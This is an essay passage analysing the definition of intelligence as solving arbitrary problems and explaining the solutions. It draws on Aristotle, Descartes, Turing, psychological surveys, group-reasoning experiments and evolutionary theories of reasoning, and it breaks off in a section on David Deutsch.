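# Can intelligence be defined as solving arbitrary problems and explaining the solutions to others?

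## What the definition says and where it comes from

Intelligence is the general mental ability behind learning, reasoning and coping with new situations. Psychologists have tried to define it for more than a century and philosophers for far longer, and they still disagree. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, none of them standard. The question has become more pressing with talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Whether such a system exists depends partly on what general intelligence is.

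Under one proposed definition, the solve-and-explain definition, a generally intelligent being can solve arbitrary problems and explain its solutions to others. The main alternatives are performance definitions, which treat intelligence as success at tasks or goals and have no separate requirement to explain anything. Legg and Hutter offer a well-known one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they have also expressed as a formula.

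The essay discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* compares today's AI language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which it treats as a system that gives accurate answers when asked, to argue that a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals. This oracle also doesn't have to explain its answers. That doesn't matter under a performance definition, but under the solve-and-explain definition, an oracle that could never explain why its answers were right would not be generally intelligent.

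The exact wording has no known author, but it combines ideas from several traditions. The solving half is easier to trace. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took intelligence to be "the ability to solve hard problems", and many psychologists have said something similar. AGI research typically insists on breadth. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes a 2007 description of AGI as solving "general problems in a non-domain-restricted way", as a human can. The explaining half has roots in philosophy, from Aristotle to the physicist David Deutsch, who regards people as universal explainers, and in social science, notably the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people evolved reasoning to exchange arguments. Related work in social psychology concerns how people make one another smarter. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (2024) describes this subject as underexplored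 because psychologists generally treat intelligence as something that either individuals or groups have.

### The words one at a time

"Arbitrary" could mean every possible problem. Probably nothing meets that standard, and *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, denies that general intelligence requires it. A more modest sense is any problem someone picks, without a list set in advance. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo fail even this standard. Both beat the best human players, but *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) points out that neither could do anything except play its game. A third sense covers the range of problems humans can solve, as the 2007 description of AGI does. That standard is attainable, but it makes the definition depend on the abilities of one species.

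"Solve" is less simple than it looks, because a correct result can come about in ways that few people would call intelligent. Chen discusses the marshmallow experiment, in which children could get more marshmallows by waiting. A child who ended up with more may have foreseen the gain, or may have wanted one immediately and got more by accident. The computer scientist Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, adds the case of exhaustive search, which solves many problems perfectly by trying every possibility, yet which people usually don't consider intelligent. Cases like these are a large part of the appeal of the second condition, explaining the solution. An explanation might distinguish the child with foresight from the lucky one. It does less well with exhaustive search, because "I tried everything" is an honest explanation, even though it gives a listener no way to do better next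 time.

The word "explain" needs the most care, because explaining a solution is different from justifying it. Suppose someone says that 4,527 is divisible by 9 because its digits add up to 18, and a listener asks why the digits matter. Replying that a textbook gives the rule, or that a calculator confirms the answer, is a justification, a reason offered to make others accept the solution. An explanation shows why the solution works. For example, the speaker could point out that 10, 100 and 1,000 are each one more than a multiple of 9, so replacing 4,000 by 4, 500 by 5 and 20 by 2 removes only multiples of 9. A listener who follows this can go on to solve problems nobody mentioned, such as working out that the same method works for 3, and for 7 in base eight. This gain in the listener's own problem-solving is knowledge transfer, which an experimenter could measure to assess the explaining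 half of the definition.

The speaker may have used the calculator and worked out the point about multiples of 9 afterwards. The explanation is still good, and the listener learns just as much from it, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not match how the speaker reached the solution. We have to choose whether the definition requires faithfulness, and the choice matters a lot for machines.

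The word "others" makes intelligence depend in part on an audience. Most adults could follow the explanation of the digit rule but a five-year-old could not, and the speaker is no less intelligent when talking to the child. So the definition has to mean explaining to a person or system able to follow. It also has to require the ability to explain rather than the habit, because a castaway with nobody to talk to would still have general intelligence. And if the recipient had to be human, a species that explained things only to its own members would fail the definition for reasons that have little to do with its minds.

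### Four claims in one sentence

People who define intelligence as solving problems and explaining the solutions may mean different things, and an objection that refutes one version of the definition may not apply to another.

On the strict reading, something is generally intelligent if and only if it has both abilities. One clear counterexample would refute this. A person who solved problems of every kind but could never convey how would show that explaining isn't necessary. A machine that played back stored solutions and explanations might show that the two abilities aren't sufficient, if anyone could build one with a large enough stock. The strict reading also has the problem that nobody meets it if "arbitrary" means every problem.

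The evidence reading is less strict and allows rare exceptions. Solving and explaining might be good signs of an intelligence that consists in something else, just as a high temperature is evidence of infection without being an infection. An easy way to produce convincing explanations without any understanding would weaken this reading, because explanations would then stop distinguishing those who understand from those who don't.

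On the origin reading, intelligence evolved for solving problems and explaining the solutions to others. This is a claim about history, so castaways are irrelevant to it, as are machines, which have no evolutionary history. The claim would be weaker if animals that live alone were found to solve equally broad problems, or if explaining were a late by-product of abilities that our ancestors needed for other things. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't define intelligence, because a trait's original function can differ from its current one. Feathers, for example, probably evolved before flight but are still useful for flying.

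The highest-grade reading grants intelligence to animals and to experts who cannot explain their solutions, so animals are no objection to it. It reserves the top rank for beings that can also explain, and that ranking needs a justification. It places a being that solves a hundred problems and explains them all above one that solves a million and explains none. If explaining enlarges the range of problems that the explainer or the explainer's group can go on to solve, that is a good reason for the ranking. Without some such effect, the ranking looks like a preference.

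### Aristotle, Descartes and Turing

The pairing of solving with explaining is centuries older than computers, so explaining was not added to the definition because machines had become good at solving. There is some basis for suspecting that it was. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it.

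In the fourth century BC Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, contrasted people of experience, who know that something works, with people who also know why. He accepted that experience may do better in practice, since a physician with theory and no experience will often fail to cure. Yet he called those who know the causes wiser, and he took the ability to teach as "a sign" of knowing. Treating teaching as a sign fits the evidence reading, and ranking knowledge of causes higher partly fits the highest-grade reading. He also recognized that a person can have the ability to solve a problem or to explain the solution without having both.

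A closer precedent appears near the end of Part V of *A Discourse on Method* (1637), where Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as far as possible. He gave two tests for telling them from real people. The first was speech. He argued that a machine might utter words on cue, asking what someone wants if touched in one place and crying out in pain if touched in another, but could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said in its presence. The second was breadth of action. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, because each action requires its own arrangement of parts. By contrast, he called reason "an universal instrument", of use on every occasion.

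Descartes distinguished speech from the voice. He noted that magpies and parrots can pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. He also argued that outdoing humans at particular tasks doesn't show that animals have minds, since a clock keeps time more exactly than we can and nobody credits it with one. If anything, he took such narrow skill as evidence against reason. Still, his speech test is weaker than the definition's requirement to explain solutions, because declaring one's thoughts and replying sensibly demands much less than showing someone why a solution works.

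He then concluded that animals have no reason at all. He argued that speech takes very little reason, since even the dullest people manage it, so a creature that cannot speak must have none. This shifts from the evidence reading to the strict one. The argument holds only if speech depends on reason and on nothing else that animals might lack, and the fact that deaf people invent signs does not establish that. In Part VI Descartes gave a separate reason to value explanation, which is that it helps the recipients, whatever it reveals about the explainer. If researchers publish what they find, their successors can begin where they stopped, and "we might collectively proceed much farther than each by himself could do".

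Three centuries later, the mathematician Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He chose questions and answers partly because they suit almost any field of human activity, so the game tests breadth as well as conversation. He also undercut Descartes's reason for thinking that machines could not have such breadth. With enough storage and a suitable program, one digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so a new task requires new instructions but no new organs.

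Turing describes the oral examination in his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who refused to equate a machine with a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt and know that it had written it. Turing answered that examiners already ask questions to find out whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner suggests replacing the summer's day in Shakespeare's line with "a spring day", and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

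This is a good test because the examiner keeps altering the problem. A candidate who had memorised a defence of the line would run out of answers after a question or two, whereas one who understands why the word is there can deal with each new variant. Dealing with the variants is close to explanation in the sense used here. However, the examination does not establish that the explanation is faithful, because the candidate may have picked "summer's" for no reason and thought of the scansion only when asked.

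The two tests also work in opposite directions, since Descartes used failure to rule machines and animals out, while Turing used success to let machines in. Turing accepted that the objection that a machine might think in some unhuman way, and so lose the game, was "a very strong one." Wang therefore reads winning the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Anyone who wants the strict reading has to defend success as both necessary and sufficient, which neither of these texts does. Success has not settled much in practice either. Scientific American notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025 and that this barely made the news.

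### How rare the explaining half is

The pairing of problem solving with explanation is old, but hardly anyone who sets out to define intelligence uses it. The 71 definitions that Legg and Hutter collected divide as follows by the words they contain.

| Source of the definitions | Number | "Problem" or "goal" | "Understand" or "comprehend" | Language | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries, encyclopaedias, joint statements | 18 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
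| Psychologists | 35 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 71 | 21 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Counting words is a crude method, since the total rises from 21 to 25 if "end", "objective" and "solution" also count. The two mentions of language are in the Columbia Encyclopedia, which lists "using language fluently", and in the Wikipedia entry of October 2006, which includes comprehending language. Neither is about explaining to others how one solved a problem.

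Outside AI research, only a minority of definitions include even the solving half. Over half of AI researchers' definitions mention problems or goals, compared with one in five of psychologists'. Two thirds of the definitions from dictionaries and joint statements mention understanding, but none of the 53 from individual researchers do. A likely reason is that researchers want something they can measure, and understanding is hard to measure directly. If so, the explaining half has a natural role, since we usually find out whether someone understands something by asking them to explain it.

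Legg and Hutter would reply that their definition is missing nothing. They hold that it already includes understanding implicitly, because understanding helps an agent succeed in many environments. The same argument would apply to explaining. If explaining helps an agent reach its goals, a definition based on performance already covers it, and if it doesn't help, it is unclear why it should count. This is probably the most serious challenge to the solve-and-explain definition, and the social and philosophical arguments for that definition are largely attempts to answer it.

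More recent surveys have the same gap. Chen compares six definitions, based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning and prediction, and none involves explaining. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) reduces five established definitions to four properties: motivation, predicting the effects of actions, understanding causality and learning from experience. Understanding causes is most of what one needs in order to explain, but the list doesn't require a being to share that understanding with others.

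None of this refutes the definition. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use words. Wang separates dictionary definitions, which report common usage, from working definitions, which propose a usage that people must be persuaded to accept. The solve-and-explain definition is clearly a working definition.

### Wang's four criteria

Wang judges working definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up for the concept of probability: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. These requirements are matters of degree and conflict with one another, so researchers who weigh them differently will choose different definitions.

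For Wang, similarity means that a definition must fit a normal human being and must not exclude non-human intelligence from the start. The solve-and-explain definition fails the first requirement if "arbitrary" means every problem, and the second if "others" means humans. It does fairly well if both words are used in their modest senses. It even improves on a definition based on problem-solving alone, because it captures some of people's reluctance to call a rigid or lucky solver intelligent.

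The definition does badly on exactness. Chen considers inexactness the worst flaw of defining intelligence as complex problem-solving, since a problem's complexity depends on the solver. Replacing "complex" with "arbitrary" leaves open which problems to set and how many. "Explain" is also vague, although we can test whether an explanation transfers knowledge.

The solve-and-explain definition also leaves unclear whether an explanation must be faithful or only helpful, and Wang's notation helps to show why this matters. He describes any agent by three sequences, its percepts *P* (what comes in), its internal states *S* and its actions *A* (what goes out). A performance definition depends only on *P* and *A*. An explanation is an output, so it is part of *A*. If any explanation that helps the recipient is enough, the solve-and-explain definition is very nearly a performance definition with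 one compulsory task. It involves *S* only if the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it must match what went on inside the agent. That version differs more deeply from rival definitions and is much harder to test.

Requiring explanations could help the definition most by making it more fruitful. Chen imagines AI systems so capable that the only problems hard enough to separate them are ones whose answers no human knows. People could not then tell from the answers alone which system is more intelligent, but they could check an explanation if they were able to follow it and try it on other problems. This benefit has not yet been shown, and it would be lost if the systems could explain only the easy part of what they do.

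Chen gives the problem-solving definition full marks for simplicity, and adding a second condition can only make it less simple. The added complexity is justified if explaining picks out something that solving misses. But if every sufficiently broad solver can explain its solutions anyway, the second condition is redundant because it follows from the first.

### Whose definition it is

The four criteria don't address what a definition of intelligence treats as valuable, which is the central question of *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024). The paper calls intelligence a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. It argues that every definition of AGI carries political and social values, and that problems arise when people present these as technical details. It counts the choice between judging outcomes and judging the processes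 behind them as value-laden, even when researchers prefer outcomes only because outcomes are easier to measure.

The explaining half of the definition clearly expresses values of this kind. It gives more credit for knowledge that other people can learn and use than for skill that stays with its owner. It could also be unfair to people who have trouble communicating. Disability advocates cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related complaint, that standard intelligence tests ignore how disabled people perform in a wider social setting. Performance definitions are no more neutral. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which ranks paid work above other kinds.

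That wording has had legal weight. Scientific American reported that under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and that some of Microsoft's rights depended on the outcome. A panel using the charter's definition would have no reason to ask for explanations, except in jobs such as teaching, where explaining is the work.

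## The social-science case: solving problems and giving reasons in groups

Researchers' definitions of intelligence almost never mention explaining, but psychologists have also asked ordinary people what they look for when they judge one another's intelligence. If most people had both solving and explaining in mind, the solve-and-explain definition would describe a concept we already have. The second argument is that reasoning evolved for exchanging reasons with others, and that groups who do this can solve problems that most of their members fail alone. The evidence about groups is much stronger than the evidence about what people mean by intelligence.

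### What people mean by intelligence

The psychologist Robert Sternberg and colleagues asked people in a college library, a supermarket and a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) describes two further experiments. In one, experts and laypeople rated the listed behaviours. In the other, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and rated their intelligence. Experts and laypeople had similar ideas of what an intelligent person is like, and people used these ideas to judge themselves and others.

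According to Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, the team's 1981 journal article reported three factors in Americans' conceptions of intelligence: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. (A factor is a set of items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together.) This looks close to the solve-and-explain definition, since explaining a solution takes all three, but someone can have all three and still explain badly. A good mechanic who is also a witty talker and a considerate friend would do well on every factor, but might be very bad at telling an apprentice why a repair works.

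Experts on testing give even less support to the explaining half of the definition. For *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, Snyderman and Rothman sent a questionnaire in September 1984 to 1,020 members of scholarly organisations in psychology, education and related fields, and 661 completed it. One question asked them to tick every important element of intelligence in a list of 13. Of those who answered, 99.3% ticked abstract thinking or reasoning, 97.7% problem-solving ability, 96% the capacity to acquire knowledge and 71% linguistic competence. The list included neither explaining nor any social skill, which could account for the low support for them. Respondents could write in other elements, but no addition came from more than 2% of them. People tend to leave such spaces blank, and some may have thought that "reasoning" covered explanation. Still, if experts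 had considered explaining essential, more of them would probably have written it in.

Studies outside the West find a much larger social element in people's ideas of intelligence. Sternberg and Kaufman report that Chewa adults in Zambia emphasise social responsibility, cooperativeness and obedience, and that the Baoulé of West Africa emphasise service to family and community and respect for elders. In Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in social relationships. The Luo of Kenya have separate words for four kinds of intelligence, based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative. All these ideas of intelligence also include cognitive skill. Views differ within countries too. In San Jose, California, Latino parents stressed social competence more than Anglo or Asian parents did.

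These findings count against treating intelligence as a purely private talent for puzzles, but they give much weaker support for making explanation part of the definition. An obedient child may do what adults ask without hearing or giving reasons. The Yoruba concept comes closest to including explanation, because it involves seeing all sides of an issue and putting it in context, but it also values listening over mere talking. The Wolof expect people of higher standing to speak less.

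The philosopher Curry (2021) argues in *Street Smarts* that, despite this variety, people who call someone intelligent always mean that the person is comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the speaker considers worth solving. In Usenge, a Kenyan community where more than 95% of children have parasitic illnesses, many families value skill with herbal remedies above schooling. Sternberg and a colleague found that children there who knew more about the remedies tended to do worse on a test of English vocabulary. A community that values herbal skill and one that values schooling would therefore call different children clever, but both would be choosing children who are good at solving the problems the community values.

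Curry's account does not make explaining a condition of intelligence. Explaining can still count, because getting a confused listener to understand something is an intellectual problem, and many communities value people who can do it. But it then counts as one task among many, as it would under a performance definition. Making it part of intelligence itself requires an argument that solving and explaining belong together, and evolutionary theories offer one.

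### From outwitting others to persuading them

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, noted that apes reason impressively in laboratories, but he knew of no wild chimpanzee that had used its full reasoning powers on a practical problem. Natural selection doesn't usually maintain abilities that use a lot of resources and do nothing, so the apes presumably needed theirs for something, but apparently not for getting food. Chimpanzees catch termites by poking probes into their mounds, and a researcher who tried it concluded that nobody could work out beforehand which probe to use or where to stick it. He had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Humphrey also watched gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play.

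Humphrey answered that apes need their intelligence for dealing with one another. Young animals learn techniques from older ones, so the group benefits from keeping several generations together. Those animals then compete for food and mates, and each does best by outmanoeuvring the rest without wrecking the group it depends on. This is harder than finding food because the other animals react, so each animal has to consider several possible replies to every move, as in chess. Cleverer animals also leave more offspring, so over the generations everyone's rivals get cleverer, and competing with them takes still more intelligence. Humphrey concluded that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together".

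If Humphrey was right, intelligence evolved for life with others, but hardly for explaining things to them. In social competition, as in chess, explaining your plans to an opponent helps him win. Humphrey described teaching mostly as imitation, possibly supplemented by formal lessons. He also suggested that techniques passed down can substitute for intelligence, since an animal that copies a good method doesn't need to invent one.

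*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) gives the exchange of reasons a much bigger role. Its argumentative theory starts from the fact that people depend heavily on what others tell them, although others may be mistaken or lying. Someone who believes everything will often be wrong, and someone who believes only trusted friends will miss a lot of useful information. Reasons help with both problems because a listener can assess a reason without trusting the speaker. In an example from Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory*, Martin tells Sarah to take subway line B instead of line A. She may ignore him, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning. The ability to exchange reasons could spread because speakers who give reasons get more of their messages accepted, and listeners gain true beliefs that they would otherwise have rejected.

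In this theory, "reasoning" means only finding and evaluating reasons. Most thinking, including most inference, happens without it. If this ability evolved for argument, we should expect people to be biased and lazy when they produce reasons. They would look mainly for points that support their own side and spend little effort perfecting them, because the listener's objections will show which ones need work. As listeners, they would be demanding but still accept a good argument against their own view.

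Much of what psychologists know fits these predictions. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people working alone think the ball costs 10 cents and then find support for that answer, though it costs 5 cents. Even three-year-olds evaluate reasons to some extent. In one experiment, they were more likely to believe a character who had seen which way a dog went than one who gave the circular argument that the dog went this way because it went this way. Mercier and Sperber built their theory partly to explain biases that psychologists had already found, so those biases are weaker evidence for it than successful new predictions would be.

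Taken at face value, the argumentative theory also supports a different definition, on which intelligent beings solve problems and justify their solutions rather than explain them. Martin's remark about line A is a justification. It gets Sarah onto the right train but teaches her nothing about how to plan a journey. A successful justification is also an explanation only when listeners are hard to satisfy. For example, it is difficult to convince a sceptic of the answer to a logic puzzle without showing why it is right.

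In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, the philosopher Cathal O'Madagain and the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2021) argue that our ancestors first learned to coordinate their actions, later their beliefs, and eventually their reasons for acting and believing. They claim that coordinating on reasons made innovation much faster and culture more stable. People who know why their elders' method works can compare it with a rival method and keep the better one, while people who know only that their elders used it can just copy it or drop it. This supports including explanation in the definition of intelligence, because it implies that explaining solutions makes a group better at solving problems.

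### Who persuades whom

Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether reasons have this effect in small groups in their 2014 paper, *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. Psychologists already knew that groups do far better than individuals on problems with a demonstrably correct answer, but they didn't know why. On one famous logic task, 10% to 20% of people succeed alone, compared with 70% to 80% in small groups. The member with the right answer might persuade the others by explaining it, or simply by being the most confident. Confidence clearly has some influence. In an earlier study, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

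Trouche and colleagues first tested arguments without the influence of confidence. They gave 42 students three trick problems, including the bat-and-ball problem, and then showed them a printed argument from an earlier participant. Students with the wrong answer read an argument for the right one in 40 cases and switched in 18. Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one in 35 cases and never switched.

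In their next puzzle, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people online who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading an argument like the one above, and 62 of those 65 could then give a correct justification themselves. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were just as likely to switch as people who hadn't. The researchers also altered the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the same arguments. Only 1 of 26 people gave up the correct answer, so the logic had persuaded people before, not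 the wording.

In the main experiment, 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel worked on the Linda puzzle alone and then discussed it in 25 groups of three to five until they agreed. Afterwards, each student worked alone on two new puzzles. One had the same structure as the original, and the other looked similar but had "cannot be determined" as its answer, so nobody could solve both by repeating the answer "yes". The analysis covers 87 students in 22 groups.

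Working alone, 19 of the 87 participants (22%) solved the original puzzle. After discussion, 55 (63%) had the right answer. In 11 of the groups, at least one member had been right beforehand, and all 11 groups ended up with the right answer. In five of them, a single person persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer although no member had started with it. Confidence doesn't explain this, because in 4 of the 11 groups the most confident member had started with a wrong answer.

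The perfect record depends on excluding one group. One of its members had found the right answer alone, but the group gave a different one because they reasoned that widowed people or people in civil unions might count as neither married nor unmarried. Trouche and colleagues thought this defensible and left the group out. Counting it as a failure would make the record 11 out of 12, which is still impressive.

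For the definition, it matters more whether the students understood the solution or merely accepted it. Of the 87 students, 34 (39%) got both new puzzles right, compared with 22% who had solved the original alone and 63% who had agreed on the right answer in their groups. Of the 55 students whose groups succeeded, 31 solved both new puzzles. Trouche and colleagues describe these 55 as people whom the discussion had convinced, but 19 of them had been right from the start. Even if all 19 solved both new puzzles, at least 12 of the other 36 must have done so too. That is a third of the students who changed their minds, compared with 3 of the 32 students whose groups had failed. The comparison is rough because the groups weren't matched and no students spent the same time thinking alone. The results still suggest that the discussions transferred knowledge, though many students may have accepted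 the answer without learning how to solve similar puzzles.

A final experiment used 151 French fifth graders, mostly aged 10 or 11, and three arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. For each problem, some classes discussed it in groups and others heard the experimenter explain it. The children then tried a new version of the problem alone.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
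| Right alone | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| Right after group discussion | 31% | 61% | 56% |
| Groups with a right member that adopted the right answer | 6 of 6 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 13 |
| Solved new version after discussion | 23% | 39% | 39% |
| Solved new version after experimenter's explanation | 57% | 55% | 57% |

The discussions seem much less effective than the experimenter's explanations largely because many groups contained nobody who knew the answer. Among children who had the right answer or were in a group with someone who did, 63%, 56% and 44% solved the new versions, and none of these figures differed significantly from the result for the experimenter's explanation. So children may learn about as much from a classmate who understands a problem as from an adult, although these percentages include the children who had the right answer themselves.

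Problem C, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, was an exception. Confident children often led their group to a wrong answer, and an older study had found the same with pairs of adults. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who understood the problem found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. Explanation also fails when listeners lack the necessary concepts. In an earlier experiment, discussion made 13-year-olds worse at a physics problem that required distinguishing two kinds of speed. In *Reasoning and Argumentation*, a more recent survey of the field, Mercier (2025) concludes that discussion helps most when people share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree about what it is.

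These results support what section 1 called the highest-grade reading, which ranks beings that can explain above those that can only solve. That ranking depends on explaining having some effect on what the explainer's group can go on to solve, and the experiments found such an effect. (Some researchers go further and call the group itself intelligent, which these experiments don't require.) But the results can't show that solving and explaining always go together, because Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the person also justified it properly. In the online experiment, nine people correctly answered yes but gave some other justification. The researchers judged them to be confused about the puzzle, which is plausible, but someone who solved it by a reliable hunch would have looked the same.

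### Better tools without better understanding

There are few ways to solve a logic puzzle without seeing why the answer is right, but groups can improve a device that nobody in them understands. The anthropologist Maxime Derex and colleagues showed this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving weights along its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, and each person saw the last settings the previous person had tried and how fast the wheel had gone. The wheels got considerably faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding, measured by asking which of two wheels would be faster, did not improve.

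In another version of the experiment, people could also write down a theory for the next person. These chains did no better than the others, though they should have if explaining is what lets a group keep its better solutions. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the centre and how they are balanced around it. Inheriting a theory about only one of these factors tended to make people concentrate on it and neglect the other.

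This is a serious problem for any claim that culture can accumulate only through reasons, but less so for the claim that reasons usually help. Participants learned the wheel's exact speed after every attempt, so anyone could see which setting was better and pass it on. A farmer choosing between two ways of storing seed might wait a year for a result, which could depend on the weather as much as on the method. Reasons should matter more there, because trial and error provides so little information, but the wheel experiment doesn't test that. The theories people passed on were also mostly poor, since participants who didn't know why a wheel was fast could hardly explain it to anyone else.

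In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (2015), Thomas Morgan and colleagues found that communication helps people learn to make stone tools. They had 184 people learn to strike sharp flakes from stone, as makers of some of the earliest known tools did. Some learners had only finished flakes to study, and some could watch a person at work. Others had a teacher who, depending on the condition, could help them without gestures or speech, could gesture, or could talk. Teaching improved the learners' flakes, especially when the teacher could talk. Watching alone helped little more than studying finished flakes.

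The flake-making experiment shows that talking helps people pass on a skill, but it leaves open how much of the help comes from explaining why a technique works, so it isn't clear evidence for explanation to set against the wheel experiment. A teacher who says "hit it here, closer to the edge" is giving an instruction, and the learner can make a better flake without knowing why that spot works. The experiment also measured success at the task taught, while knowledge transfer in the full sense requires success on further problems.

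### What reasoning evolved for

Intellectualists disagree with Mercier and Sperber, and hold that reasoning evolved to give individuals truer beliefs and better decisions. The traditional version of this view has trouble explaining why people's reasoning is biased towards their own side. If reasoning evolved to help people find the truth on their own, it should lead them to look for their own mistakes. Skilled reasoners are also sometimes more biased than others, so the bias can't be just a lack of skill. Wald and Smith defend a revised version in *Collectivized Intellectualism*. They agree with Mercier and Sperber that reasoning evolved for use in groups, but argue that its purpose there was to improve each member's knowledge.

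They compare reasoning in groups to wolves hunting in a pack. Each wolf hunts to feed itself and its young, but wolves can catch larger prey together than alone. Similarly, a person who argues hard for one option saves the others from having to work out the case for it, and the others can catch errors that the person would miss. Bias towards one's own view then becomes useful, provided the group's members start with different views.

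Both theories fit the experiments on groups, so Wald and Smith turn to how our ancestors lived. Early humans probably lived in small bands and rarely dealt with strangers. They knew one another's reputations and could punish liars by refusing to cooperate with them later, so they would seldom have needed arguments to overcome distrust. But they would constantly have had to decide together where to look for food or when to move on. Wald and Smith conclude that shared problem-solving more likely came first, with persuasion as a later benefit, though they don't rule out that both mattered from the start.

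This argument is probably weaker than it looks, because people also doubt those they know well. Mercier's main example is a couple choosing between two apartments. They trust each other to be honest, but they still need arguments because each may have overlooked something or they may want different things. Similarly, someone can know that a friend is honest and usually sensible and still doubt the friend's choice of hunting ground that day. If distrust includes such doubts, people in small bands would often have had reason to persuade each other.

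The disagreement affects what kind of explanation the definition could require. In Wald and Smith's account, giving reasons is part of how a group finds its answer, so solving and explaining are almost the same activity. In Mercier and Sperber's account, people usually reach a belief by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, when they need to convince someone. Those reasons may be excellent and teach the listener a great deal, but they need not reflect how the speaker reached the belief. If this second account is right, a definition that required faithful explanation would require something that reasoning didn't evolve to provide.

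Settling this dispute wouldn't make explaining part of the definition of intelligence, because what a trait evolved for needn't be what it does now, as with feathers. The best reply is that we classify organs partly by function. We call a heart that can't pump a failing heart, and perhaps an intelligence that can't explain is failing in the same way. But a failing heart is still a heart, so the comparison would imply that people who can't explain their solutions are impaired, not that they lack general intelligence. The comparison also works badly for things that didn't evolve. We call an artificial heart a heart because it pumps blood, and by the same standard a machine's intelligence would depend on what it can do, whatever human reasoning evolved for.

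A further obstacle is that these are theories of reasoning, not of intelligence as a whole. Mercier's 2025 article describes reasoning as a specialised mechanism that handles reasons well in social settings and would do quite poorly at any other task. If that is right, people solve most kinds of problems with faculties other than the one they use to explain their solutions. Humphrey separated the question of what intelligence is from the question of why it evolved. He defined it as changing one's behaviour "on the basis of valid inference from evidence", which a solitary animal can do, and then argued that it evolved for social life.

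An account of how human reasoning evolved can help us judge how far to trust explanation as a sign of understanding. If humans evolved to reason by giving and demanding reasons, that would explain why people who understand a problem can usually say why their solution works, and why asking them is a sensible test. We can't assume the same of animals that evolved to solve problems alone, or of machines that learned to produce explanations in some other way. For the test to work on them, explanation would have to be connected with understanding in a way that doesn't depend on human ancestry.

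## The philosophical case: explanation as the mark of general intelligence

Some philosophers argue that explanation and understanding are connected in any possible mind. The physicist David Deutsch argues that creating explanations is what lets a mind take on every kind of problem. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom hold that having concepts requires the ability to give reasons, which people can learn only in a community. Deutsch ties explaining closely to solving problems, but other people play little part in his account. Sellars and Brandom make other people essential, but the reasons they require can fall well short of an explanation.

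### Universal explainers

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create understanding, and he calls anything that thinks a person, whether human or machine. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people think by guessing at an explanation and then looking for faults in the guess. Evidence can help us choose between explanations we already have, but it can't produce a new one, so every explanation starts as a guess. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch concluded that people are universal explainers, meaning they can create any explanation that any mind could create.

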